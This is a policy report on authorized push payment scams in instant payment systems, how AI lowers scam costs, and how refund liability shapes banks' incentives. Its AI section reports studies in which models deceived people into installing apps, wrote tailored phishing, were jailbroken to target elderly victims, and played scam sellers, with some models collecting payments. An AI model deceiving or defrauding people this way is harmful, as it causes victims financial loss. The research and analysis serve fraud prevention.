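# Liability rules for authorized push payment fraud in instant payment systems as AI improves scams

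## How authorized payment scams work on instant payment systems

In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account to an account that somebody else controls. "Push" means that the payer starts the transfer, whereas in a card purchase the shop's bank pulls the money from the payer's account. Victims think they are protecting their savings, buying a car or helping a partner. Because they give the instruction themselves, the payment counts as authorized, and they have traditionally borne the loss. Banks normally refund customers for unauthorized fraud, in which a payment is made without the account holder's consent, for example with stolen card details.

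Authorized push payment (APP) scams have grown alongside instant payment systems, which move money between accounts within seconds and normally give the payer no right to recall it. Britain's Faster Payments, Brazil's Pix, India's UPI and Kenya's M-Pesa all work this way, but the four countries divide the losses from scams differently. Since October 2024, British payment firms (the banks and other businesses that hold accounts and execute payments) have had to refund eligible victims. Victims elsewhere depend more on limited compensation, a firm's goodwill or someone freezing the money in time. How countries divide the losses matters more as AI makes these scams cheaper to run.

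### A bank-impersonation scam from first call to cash-out

In 2025, British payment firms confirmed 6,016 cases in which criminals posed as bank staff or police, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade association. The average loss was about £9,200, spread over three payments.

Before contacting a target, the criminal needs some facts about them, which data breaches and earlier scams supply, and a "mule account" to receive the money. The account's holder may have lent it for a fee, or someone may have opened it with false documents. The receiving firm, which is the payment firm where the money first arrives, has its first chance to detect a mule account when it checks a new customer. It can also keep watching for accounts that behave like mules. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes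 a detection tool that the central bank had a subsidiary build for this purpose. Online platforms could take down the advertisements that recruit mules.

The customer then receives a text message about a payment they do not recognize, followed by a call from someone claiming to be from the fraud department. The telecom company could block a call that displays a false number. India has told firms to call customers about transactions from numbers starting with 1600, so that customers can recognize real calls. In Britain, some mobile networks send banks a live signal that helps them spot a scam call in progress.

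The caller claims that thieves have got into the customer's account and that the money must be moved to a "safe account" at once. The customer could stop the scam by hanging up and calling the number on the back of their card. The caller puts much of their effort into preventing this by creating urgency and ordering the customer to stay on the line. In one variant, a caller posing as a police officer asks the customer to help with an undercover investigation into the customer's own bank branch, which gives the customer a reason to lie to the cashier.

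The customer opens the banking app on their usual phone, logs in correctly, adds a new payee and sends the money. Passwords and fingerprint checks don't stop the payment, because they are designed to keep out strangers and the real customer is making it. The victim's own payment firm, known as the sending firm, has to rely on other evidence, such as the new payee, the unusual amount and the rapidly falling balance. It can show a warning, check the payee's name, hold the payment or refuse it. In a branch, staff can call the police under the UK's Banking Protocol, which UK Finance credits with saving customers £58.8 million in 2025. But nearly four in five APP scam payments that year went through mobile banking, where there is no cashier and the caller can tell the victim how to respond to each screen.

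The money reaches the mule account seconds after the victim sends it. The receiving firm can see a large credit to an account that rarely gets one, followed by an order to send the money on. Brazilian firms may freeze a suspicious Pix credit for up to 72 hours while they investigate, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026).

If nobody freezes the stolen money, the criminal splits it among further accounts. The glossary of Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) defines a "second-generation mule" as an account that receives funds from another mule and has no direct contact with the victim. The Banco Central do Brasil depicts the same pattern as a tree spreading across several banks. Some of the tree's branches end at honest sellers from whom the criminal has bought something. This makes the money harder to recover,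 because the last account to receive it may belong to someone who did nothing wrong.

Finally, the scammers cash out by withdrawing the money from a cash machine, transferring it abroad or buying cryptocurrency. A firm can sometimes still intervene at this stage. *Inclusão e cidadania financeira*, by the central bank's president, Galípolo (2026), lists among other recent Brazilian measures a rule that crypto firms must hold incoming sums above US$10,000 for 24 hours before sending them to an exchange abroad or to a wallet that only the customer controls.

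The victim may discover the fraud only when they call the real bank. The sending firm then has to alert the receiving firm, which has to alert the next firm that received the money. Each alert has to arrive before the money is moved again, and a transfer takes only seconds. The Reserve Bank of India uses the term "golden hour" for the period just after a fraudulent payment, when there is still money to freeze.

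No company in this chain sees the whole scam. The telecom company can know about the call but not the payment. The sending firm knows about the payment but can only guess at the conversation, and the receiving firm has never dealt with the victim.

### Authorized and unauthorized payments

The law treats the two kinds of fraud differently because a bank account is a debt the bank owes the customer, and the bank may reduce that debt only on the customer's instruction. When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the customer has given no such instruction, so in law the bank has paid out its own money and must restore the account. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require it to do so by the end of the next business day, with exceptions for a customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. India's central bank also caps what customers can lose to unauthorized electronic payments.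 In Britain, victims of unauthorized fraud get a full refund in more than 98% of cases, according to industry figures carried by FF News (2025).

In an APP scam, the customer instructs the bank to make the payment. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), criminals had deceived a woman into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction from its customer, and that whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern. Victims therefore have a right to a refund only if a special rule creates one. Across all British APP cases, including many that the new refund rule does not cover, victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025.

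The traditional division of responsibility makes some practical sense, because banks control account security and customers choose whom to pay. It made more sense when payments were slow. A cheque takes time to clear, and a card payer can dispute a purchase and have the payment reversed (a chargeback). The Reserve Bank of India points out that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. In 2025, British banks stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud by value, compared with 70% of attempts to break into accounts through online, mobile and telephone banking. The comparison is loose, since forging a cheque is a different crime from stealing a password, but it is consistent with the idea that having time to check a payment helps a lot in stopping fraud.

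Better security has also led criminals to trick customers into sending them money. The Reserve Bank of India now calls account takeover negligible and puts most payment fraud in the authorized category. In Britain, criminals stole £104.4 million in 2025 by breaking into accounts remotely and £576.4 million through APP scams. Unauthorized fraud was still higher overall, at £703.4 million, because of card fraud. For bank transfers, however, the losses that the law traditionally left with customers are now more than five times those it required banks to refund.

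### Types of scam

UK Finance groups eight types of APP scam into two categories. In "malicious redirection" scams, the victim means to pay someone legitimate or move money somewhere safe, and the criminal diverts it. Examples include bank and police impersonation, fake tax demands, invoices with altered account details and emails from a supposed chief executive. In "malicious payee" scams, the victim pays the intended recipient but is deceived about what the recipient will do with the money. These include purchase, investment and romance scams, as well as advance fee scams, in which the victim pays a charge to release a prize or inheritance that does not exist.

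The British figures for 2025 show how different these crimes are in size and shape. The averages follow from UK Finance's totals.

| Scam type | Cases | Total loss | Average loss per case | Payments per case | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or police impersonation | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Investment | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 | 3.8 | 48% |
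| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 | 9.7 | 67% |

An impersonation scam depends on panic, and the victim has to believe the lie for an hour or so. Anything that interrupts the call may cause the scam to fail, and a name check can reveal that the "safe account" belongs to a stranger.

In a purchase scam, the victim usually makes one small payment to a person who advertised a phone, a holiday let or a concert ticket. The seller may use a real name that matches the account, and the payment resembles millions of honest ones. Criminals often steer the buyer from the marketplace's protected checkout to a bank transfer, so the marketplace has a chance the bank lacks to prevent the loss.

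Investment and romance scams run for weeks or months. They often begin with small payments, which make the later large ones look less unusual, and by then the victim trusts the criminal more than the bank's warning. A hold of a few hours is less effective against a belief the victim has held for months. Many victims also report the scam long after paying, when it is too late to freeze the money.

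APP fraud in Britain has shifted toward types of scam that are harder to interrupt. Redirection scams fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses in all four malicious payee types reached record highs. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and payment warnings probably explain the fall in bank impersonation. That is plausible, but its figures cannot separate those effects from the effects of name checks or of criminals switching to more profitable scams. Impersonation attempts are still common. In a survey for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, PSR (2025), over a third of adults reported being targeted, most often by someone posing as a business, but those who lost money had most often lost it to a purchase scam.

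### Faster Payments, Pix, UPI and M-Pesa

Faster Payments opened in 2008 and is run by Pay.UK. People and businesses use it for about five billion everyday bank transfers a year. Many competing banks and payment companies hold the accounts, and the smaller ones often connect through a larger one. Victims sent 486,050 scam payments over the system in 2025, worth £460.9 million. That is roughly one payment in ten thousand, so if a sending firm's detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments, it would stop about a hundred of them for every scam payment.

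Brazil's central bank owns Pix, writes its rules, operates the settlement system and keeps the directory that links a phone number or tax number to an account. Pix opened in November 2020. The Banco Central do Brasil counted almost 80 billion Pix payments in 2025, worth more than R$35 trillion, and 148 million people and 12 million companies using the system in December alone. Galípolo estimates that these people are about 86% of Brazilian adults. Most payments are small, with 71% for R$100 or less. Banks, cooperatives and newer payment companies all hold Pix accounts, so a criminal can spread money across several institutions in a minute.

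The National Payments Corporation of India developed the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) under the supervision of the Reserve Bank. In 2025, UPI carried more than 16 billion payments a month, the most of the four systems, ranging from street-stall purchases to transfers between relatives. It separates the payment app from the bank more than Faster Payments or Pix do. Customers mostly use apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay to pay from accounts at hundreds of banks, so the company that designs the payment screen is often not the one that holds the account.

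M-Pesa differs in that Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, runs it and holds the customers' accounts, while a network of agents turns balances into cash. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), Kenya had no clear law on mobile money when M-Pesa started in 2007, so it launched with a letter of no objection from the central bank. By June 2025, Kenya had 47.7 million mobile money accounts across all providers, equal to about 91% of the population, though one person can hold several. M-Pesa has the large majority of these accounts.

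When one M-Pesa customer deceives another, Safaricom is both the sending and the receiving firm, and often the telecom company that carried the call. It can freeze the money without asking a competitor, at least until the mule withdraws it as cash from an agent. A rule that splits the cost of refunds between the sending and receiving firms, as Britain's does, would have little effect there because Safaricom is both.

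### What the national totals count

In the first half of 2026, the latest period with British figures, APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which draws on UK Finance data. Losses for the whole of 2025 were £576.4 million in 248,070 cases. UK Finance includes only cases that its member firms have confirmed, and it counts each affected account as one case. It reports losses before any refund or recovery, and includes payments abroad and payments by large companies. UK Finance dates a case by when the firm closes it, while Frontier Economics dates each scam by when it happened, so their figures can show different trends for the same crimes.

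India's National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, where victims file complaints, recorded 2.8 million digital payment frauds worth about ₹229 billion in 2025, up from 260,000 worth about ₹5.5 billion in 2021. Reports rose about elevenfold and their value about fortyfold, though some of the rise probably comes from more people learning that the portal exists. Nearly all the growth in value came before 2025, as the 2024 total was already about ₹228 billion. The figures cover all digital payments, including cards, rather than UPI alone, and they include both authorized and unauthorized fraud.

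Neither Brazil nor Kenya appears to publish a separate total for scam payments that victims authorized. Brazil's procedure for returning Pix money covers scams, coercion and other crimes, so a count of all claims would include more than APP scams.

Ranking the countries by these numbers would be a mistake, because even Britain's own totals disagree. Banks confirmed £221.5 million of investment scam losses in 2025, while *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), from the police reporting service Report Fraud, put investment fraud at £879.8 million. The police figure is based on victims' reports, which can include money that never left by bank transfer. This fourfold gap, for one type of fraud in one country and one year, is wide enough to obscure most differences between countries.

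## What AI changes in payment scams

AI can make each scam conversation cheaper, tailor the approach to one person, keep up long conversations with thousands of people at once, work in languages the scammer does not speak, and imitate someone's voice or face. Researchers have tested persuasion, tailoring and cloned voices on people. They have measured costs mainly with simulated victims, and nobody seems to have measured how better translation affects losses. Because researchers cannot ethically steal from participants, the experiments measure outcomes such as donations, clicks or app downloads instead.

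### Persuasion by text

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models changed opinions more than every group of humans, beating ordinary online workers by 8.2 percentage points and elite debaters, who had picked the topics and had three weeks' notice, by 4.6.

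The fourth experiment comes closest to a scam because it involved real money. Each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, chatted with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had a chat about an unrelated topic. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

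Giving a spare pound to a well-known charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues also could not detect any influence on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters less for scams than for politics, because the victim of an instant payment scam only has to stay persuaded until they send the money.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation than with the number of true ones, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false. This suggests that AI has its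 largest advantage in typed conversations, such as those used in many investment and romance scams. An AI cannot speak 294 words in a second, so the result may not apply to bank impersonation over the phone.

A second experiment shows that AI persuasion depends heavily on getting the conversation started. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot to use in daily life. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21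 percentage points.

The hidden campaign failed largely because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people in that group. Scammers lie about who they are, but they bring up the money themselves, so a scam already under way is more like the open conversation. The experiment makes it less likely that a chatbot could casually steer large numbers of users into a fake investment. A scammer still needs an advertisement, a text message, a dating profile or a phone call to reach people.

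### Conversations that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. This work is an obvious candidate for automation because it is scripted and done by typing.

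All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward mentioned daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish messages, draft replies from the chat history and translate into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. But none of the insiders described a scam that ran without people. Senior staff took over to ask for money, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than using an AI model to do everything.

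Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

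This is good evidence that an AI can keep up a week-long friendship with people who think it is human, but weaker evidence that AI beats a practised scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, they and the AI recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. However, the AI agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

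In tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, models asked for help with crimes over a series of prompts gave limited information that a criminal could act on (Mai, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). This is compatible with the previous result. A model may decline to explain how to commit fraud but still write a kind message to a lonely person, because nothing in that message looks criminal.

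### Tailored messages

Most experiments on tailoring use phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 12% of people clicked on the control emails, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote without help. Having a person check the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. The AI was therefore no more effective than a skilled human, but it removed the hours of work that had made tailoring too expensive for most targets.

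AI can base phishing emails on public social media posts. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated such emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, and slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails in the survey. These were only survey ratings, and people may behave differently with their own inbox.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a trial in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent a total of 268 AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked. Because nobody received an ordinary phishing email for comparison, the trial cannot show that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but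 his bank declined the payment.

Clicking a link or responding to a well-written email is only the start of an APP scam, and is weak evidence that someone would go on to transfer money. There is even less evidence on other languages, since the main trials were in English. AI translation could matter a good deal in Brazil and India, where foreign gangs would once have needed fluent speakers, but it would do little for local criminals, who already speak the language.

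### Cloned voices and faces

Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested whether people could tell if two recordings were of the same speaker, without telling them that some voices might be artificial. Listeners accepted the clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). When asked outright whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

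The largest listening study suggests that people have become more suspicious of voices but no better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real ones, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to spot, and players caught 61.3% of them. Unlike the target of a scam call, who is busy with a supposed emergency, the players knew they were listening for fakes and could replay each clip.

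People's accuracy at telling AI voices from human ones varies a lot with the voices and the listeners. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%, but that in one, people identified a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the opening lines of scam calls, read by AI voices or by people, and were right 37.5% of the time. That is worse than guessing, but the study had only 22 listeners, two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI voices in general.

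Faces may be even harder to judge. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people correctly identified fake media of all kinds only 55.5% of the time and did best on audio. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers routinely make short video calls with a swapped face when a target wants proof that the person exists. Criminals also use fake faces to pass identity checks when they open accounts, according to the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin in the foreword to the UK Finance report. If so, AI also makes mule accounts cheaper to obtain.

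None of these experiments tested whether a cloned voice makes people more likely to pay. Cloning may not matter much in the most common impersonation scams, because customers do not know what their bank's fraud team sounds like and any confident voice can convince them. It should help most when the criminal poses as someone the victim knows, such as a relative or an employer. British losses to scams that impersonate a chief executive were £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021 in UK Finance figures. Voice cloning may be causing serious harm in individual cases, but it has not yet pushed up that total.

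### The scammer's calculation

A target is worth approaching if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

q × G > c

Here *q* is the chance that the target pays, *G* is what the scammer keeps if the target pays, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. If the scammer would keep £2,000 and each attempt costs £100, at least 5% of targets have to pay for the scammer to break even. If each attempt costs £1, the scammer breaks even when 0.05% of targets pay, or one in 2,000.

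AI could raise a scam's success rate, *q*, and lower the cost of each conversation, *c*, but the change in cost could be much larger. The AI fundraiser in the donation experiment was about three times as effective as the professionals. A similar gain for scammers would triple *q*, while cutting the cost of a conversation from £100 to £1 would divide the success rate needed to break even by 100.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, had ten AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee of up to $70 for free furniture that never arrives. The same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in a payment. The whole experiment cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, a scam that brings in $70 covers its cost if one buyer in about 4,700 pays.

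Squire instructed the simulated buyers to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee, so the 61% success rate is weak evidence of how real buyers would respond. The cost figure is more useful, but it covers only the conversation. A scammer also needs a marketplace account, a way to be paid and often a false identity. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities behind fake social media profiles often cost $70 to $100 each, enough to buy several thousand AI conversations at Squire's prices.

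If that comparison is roughly right, wasting a scammer's time will no longer hurt them much. Making accounts, phone numbers and advertisements harder to get should do more, because those will be the expensive parts of a scam. Freezing the money lowers *G*, and a good warning lowers *q*. Refunding the victim changes none of the three directly, because the payment firm pays for the refund and the criminal keeps the money.

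By making conversation less expensive for scammers, AI may also change who becomes a victim. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that scam emails often tell a story most people would find ridiculous in order to put off people who would reply and then back out. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies, and those people waste the scammer's time. The people who still reply to an absurd story are the most credulous and the most likely to pay.

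An invented example shows how this depends on cost. Suppose a plausible story gets 1,000 replies, 10 of which lead to a £2,000 payment, and an absurd one gets 50 replies, 5 of which do.

| Story | Replies | Payments | Profit if a conversation costs £100 | Profit if a conversation costs £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | –£80,000 | £19,000 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | £5,000 | £9,950 |

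When human labor costs £100 per conversation, only the absurd story makes money. If the cost falls to £1, the plausible story earns almost twice as much as the absurd one, and the scammer has no reason to drive away skeptical people.

When Gressel and colleagues did their interviews, workers in romance-baiting operations were still dropping targets who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. AI may not end this filtering altogether, because the senior staff who ask for the money can handle only so many victims. Filtering could instead happen later, after an AI has spent weeks on people a human worker would have dropped. More victims would then be people who had been fairly careful, which would make it harder to decide refund claims by asking whether the customer was careless.

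### AI's share of losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, contains the agency's first count of AI-related fraud. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) carry an "AI related" label. They account for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams make up most of the labeled losses, but only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams came from AI-related cases, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

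The label covers complaints that mention AI, so it depends on what victims noticed. The FBI thinks its count may be too low, which seems likely. Someone who spent three months texting a person they believed was a woman in Singapore has no way of knowing whether software wrote the messages. The count could also include scams run by people without AI, for instance if a victim of a fake "AI trading" fund mentions AI in the complaint. The true share could be several times the official one, and complaint data can't provide a much more precise estimate.

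British statistics do not measure AI's share of payment scams. UK Finance, in its press release on the 2025 figures, blames advances such as AI for helping criminals to "drive a surge in authorised fraud", but gives no number. Its data come from payment firms, which see the transfer but rarely the conversation between scammer and victim. The consumer group Which? also blames AI, but notes that payments abroad and between accounts at the same bank rose sharply. The British refund requirement does not cover those payments, so part of the growth could come from criminals switching to them.

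The break-even formula provides a rough test. If AI were mainly making small scams worthwhile, cases should grow faster than losses. In UK Finance figures for 2025, however, APP losses rose 19% and cases only 7%, which raised the average loss from about £2,090 to £2,320. Cases grew slightly faster than losses in the first half of 2026, which fits the prediction better, but half a year of data is weak evidence.

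The growth of investment and romance scams, which depend on long conversations, offers more support for an AI effect. But victims of investment scams can take years to realize what has happened, so some of the cases confirmed in 2025 must have begun when AI was much weaker. The value of payment fraud reported in India also barely changed between 2024 and 2025, which is another reason for caution. AI is probably adding to losses in some types of scam, but nobody can yet say by how much.

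### AI as a detector

Banks have used software to spot unusual payments for years, but in an APP scam even the device and the timing look normal, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). UK Finance reports that the industry stopped 70% of attempted unauthorized fraud by value in 2025. A comparable rate for APP scams would be hard to calculate because there is no payment to count when the intended victim hangs up.

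Detectors are better than people at recognizing cloned voices. The detector Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from systems built like language models, which are now dominant among open-source tools. Detectors also tend to do worse on voices from systems not included in their training data.

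Even 94.5% accuracy is less useful on a phone network than in a game where half the clips are fake. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, and the detector made mistakes at the same rate on real and cloned voices, it would raise about 58 false alarms for every clone it caught. The problem is worse for payments, because scams are an even smaller share of transfers. Firms can reduce the number of false alarms per scam caught by checking only riskier payments, such as large transfers to a new payee.

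General-purpose content filters do not help with scams that unfold over long text conversations. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none of the conversations were flagged. The filters are designed to detect content such as threats and hate speech, while these conversations are mostly friendly. A system built to track how a relationship develops might do better.

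Current models appear able to recognize when they are taking part in a scam. In 472 of Squire's conversations, the seller model identified the exchange as a possible scam in its messages or private reasoning, and the buyer kept their money in 339 of those. xAI's Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations, while DeepSeek's model collected a payment in 104 of its 120. Scammers can choose the model that refuses least, so refusals by other models protect people only if scammers have no good alternative.

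Scams can also be detected before the scammer and victim start talking. In a trial with a large online platform, UK Finance found that sharing the banks' intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%, although this relative figure doesn't show how many still got through. However, Heiding and Lermen note that attackers have access to the same AI models as defenders and can rewrite a message until it evades detection.

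Scammers have less room to adapt once the money moves. The payment still has to arrive in an account, and a mule account behaves in much the same way whether a person or an AI persuaded the victim. UK Finance members' shared data show 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025, or about one for every 20 confirmed APP cases.

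## How a liability rule changes incentives

The criminal ought to bear the loss from a scam, but the police rarely catch anyone and the money is usually out of reach. Before Britain required refunds, it had a voluntary refund code. In 2021, money recovered from criminals' accounts covered only about 2.7% of what victims got back under that code, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). Someone else has to bear the rest, and in the United States it is mostly the victim. In 2023, customers of the three largest banks on Zelle, an instant payment network, disputed $206 million of payments as scams and bore more than 80% of the losses, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Combating Authorized Push Payment Scams in Fast Payment Systems*.

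A refund only moves the loss from the victim to a payment firm, so the Payment Systems Regulator treated refunds as a transfer and left them out of its estimate of the policy's costs. The transfer can be worthwhile as insurance, since a bank can spread a £20,000 loss over millions of customers, while the victim may lose their retirement savings. Economists usually give another reason for liability. They argue that whoever expects to bear a loss will try to prevent it, so the loss should fall on someone who can do so.

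### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argue that if efficiency is the only goal, the cost of accidents should fall on the party that can avoid them at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, turn this into a test for courts. A court only has to decide which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the answer. The court doesn't have to work out which precautions were worth taking.

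According to the Atlanta Fed's *Addressing Authorized Push Payment Fraud in US* (2024), American banks say this party in APP scams is the customer, who should check whom they are paying. The customer knows things no bank can see, such as how they met the payee and what they expect to get for the money. But the Kansas City Fed points out that even vigilant people may miss a realistic scam, and that payment firms have chances to act at every stage. The payment system's operator can also help, because it sees transfers between all the firms. In a trial at Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, an AI model detected 56% of APP scam transactions, although that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many honest payments the model flagged.

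The cheapest cost avoider depends on the scam. Someone buying a concert ticket from a stranger can often pay by card at no extra cost, while their bank sees only an ordinary small transfer. In a bank-impersonation scam, the customer believes they are already being careful, while the bank can see their account being emptied into one opened last week. A single rule for all APP scams will therefore put some losses on the wrong party.

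Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when nobody knows who can avoid a loss most cheaply, it should fall on the party that can most easily pay or persuade whoever is best placed to prevent it. Victims cannot easily do this because they don't know beforehand which mule's bank they would need to negotiate with. Payment firms already share a rulebook and can agree on common checks or buy data from telecom companies. This is a good argument for putting the loss on payment firms as a group, but it doesn't settle how they should divide it.

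### Why shared losses lead to too little care

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is a successful scam and *L* the amount lost. The customer, the sending firm and the receiving firm can each lower *p* by taking more care, which requires money or time. Another unit of care is worthwhile for society if *L* multiplied by the reduction in *p* is greater than the value of the money and time it requires.

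Each party, however, counts only its own share of the loss. If party *i* bears a share *b*ᵢ, it keeps adding care until

*b*ᵢ × *L* × (reduction in *p* from one more unit of care) = cost of that unit

Suppose a £1,000 payment has a 2% risk of being a scam, so the expected loss is £20. A check costing £6 would halve the risk and reduce the expected loss by £10. A firm that bears the whole loss gains £4 by running the check, but a firm that bears half saves only £5, so it does not run the check even though the total saving exceeds the cost.

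Only about one Faster Payment in ten thousand is a scam, so a payment with a 2% risk is unusual. At the average risk, halving the risk on a £1,000 payment would save an expected 5 pence, so firms have to choose which payments to check. If a check costs £6 and halves the risk, a firm with full liability would check £1,000 payments with a risk above 1.2%, while a firm with half the liability would check only those above 2.4%. Splitting the loss would therefore leave payments between those two thresholds unchecked, even though checking them would prevent more expected loss than the check costs.

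The same problem appears wherever people share the results of joint work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which nobody can tell how much each member contributed. If a worker's extra effort earns the team £100 and the worker gets a quarter of it, they will make the effort only if it costs them less than £25. As Rasmusen (1987) summarizes the theorem, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can make them all work as hard as they should. The key condition is that the members' shares must add up to exactly what the team produced (Border, *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes).

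Scam losses are like negative output. When the parties' shares of the loss add up to one, at most one party can bear the whole loss at the margin. That party takes the right amount of care, given what the others do, and the others have no financial reason to take any. If two or more parties share the loss at the margin, each takes too little care.

Holmstrom's remedy is to let the shares add up to something other than the loss. For example, the sending and receiving firms could each pay £1,000 if a scam succeeded, with half the total going to the victim and half to a public fund. Halving the risk would then save each firm £10, so either would be willing to buy the £6 check. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) analyzes rules of this kind for accidents, including some in which a party pays more than 100% of the damage. In payments, however, such a rule would also double what firms gain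 from rejecting valid claims and turning away risky customers. Firms could also save money by quietly settling with the victim instead of reporting the scam.

Consumer groups nevertheless favor splitting the loss between sending and receiving firms. BEUC, the European consumer organization, recommends this in *Time to tackle payment fraud at a systemic level* (2025) so that the firms cooperate. The model supports splitting more than it first appears to, because without a split, one firm often pays nothing. In 2021, receiving firms funded less than 5% of refunds under Britain's voluntary code, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, although they are the firms that can close mule accounts.

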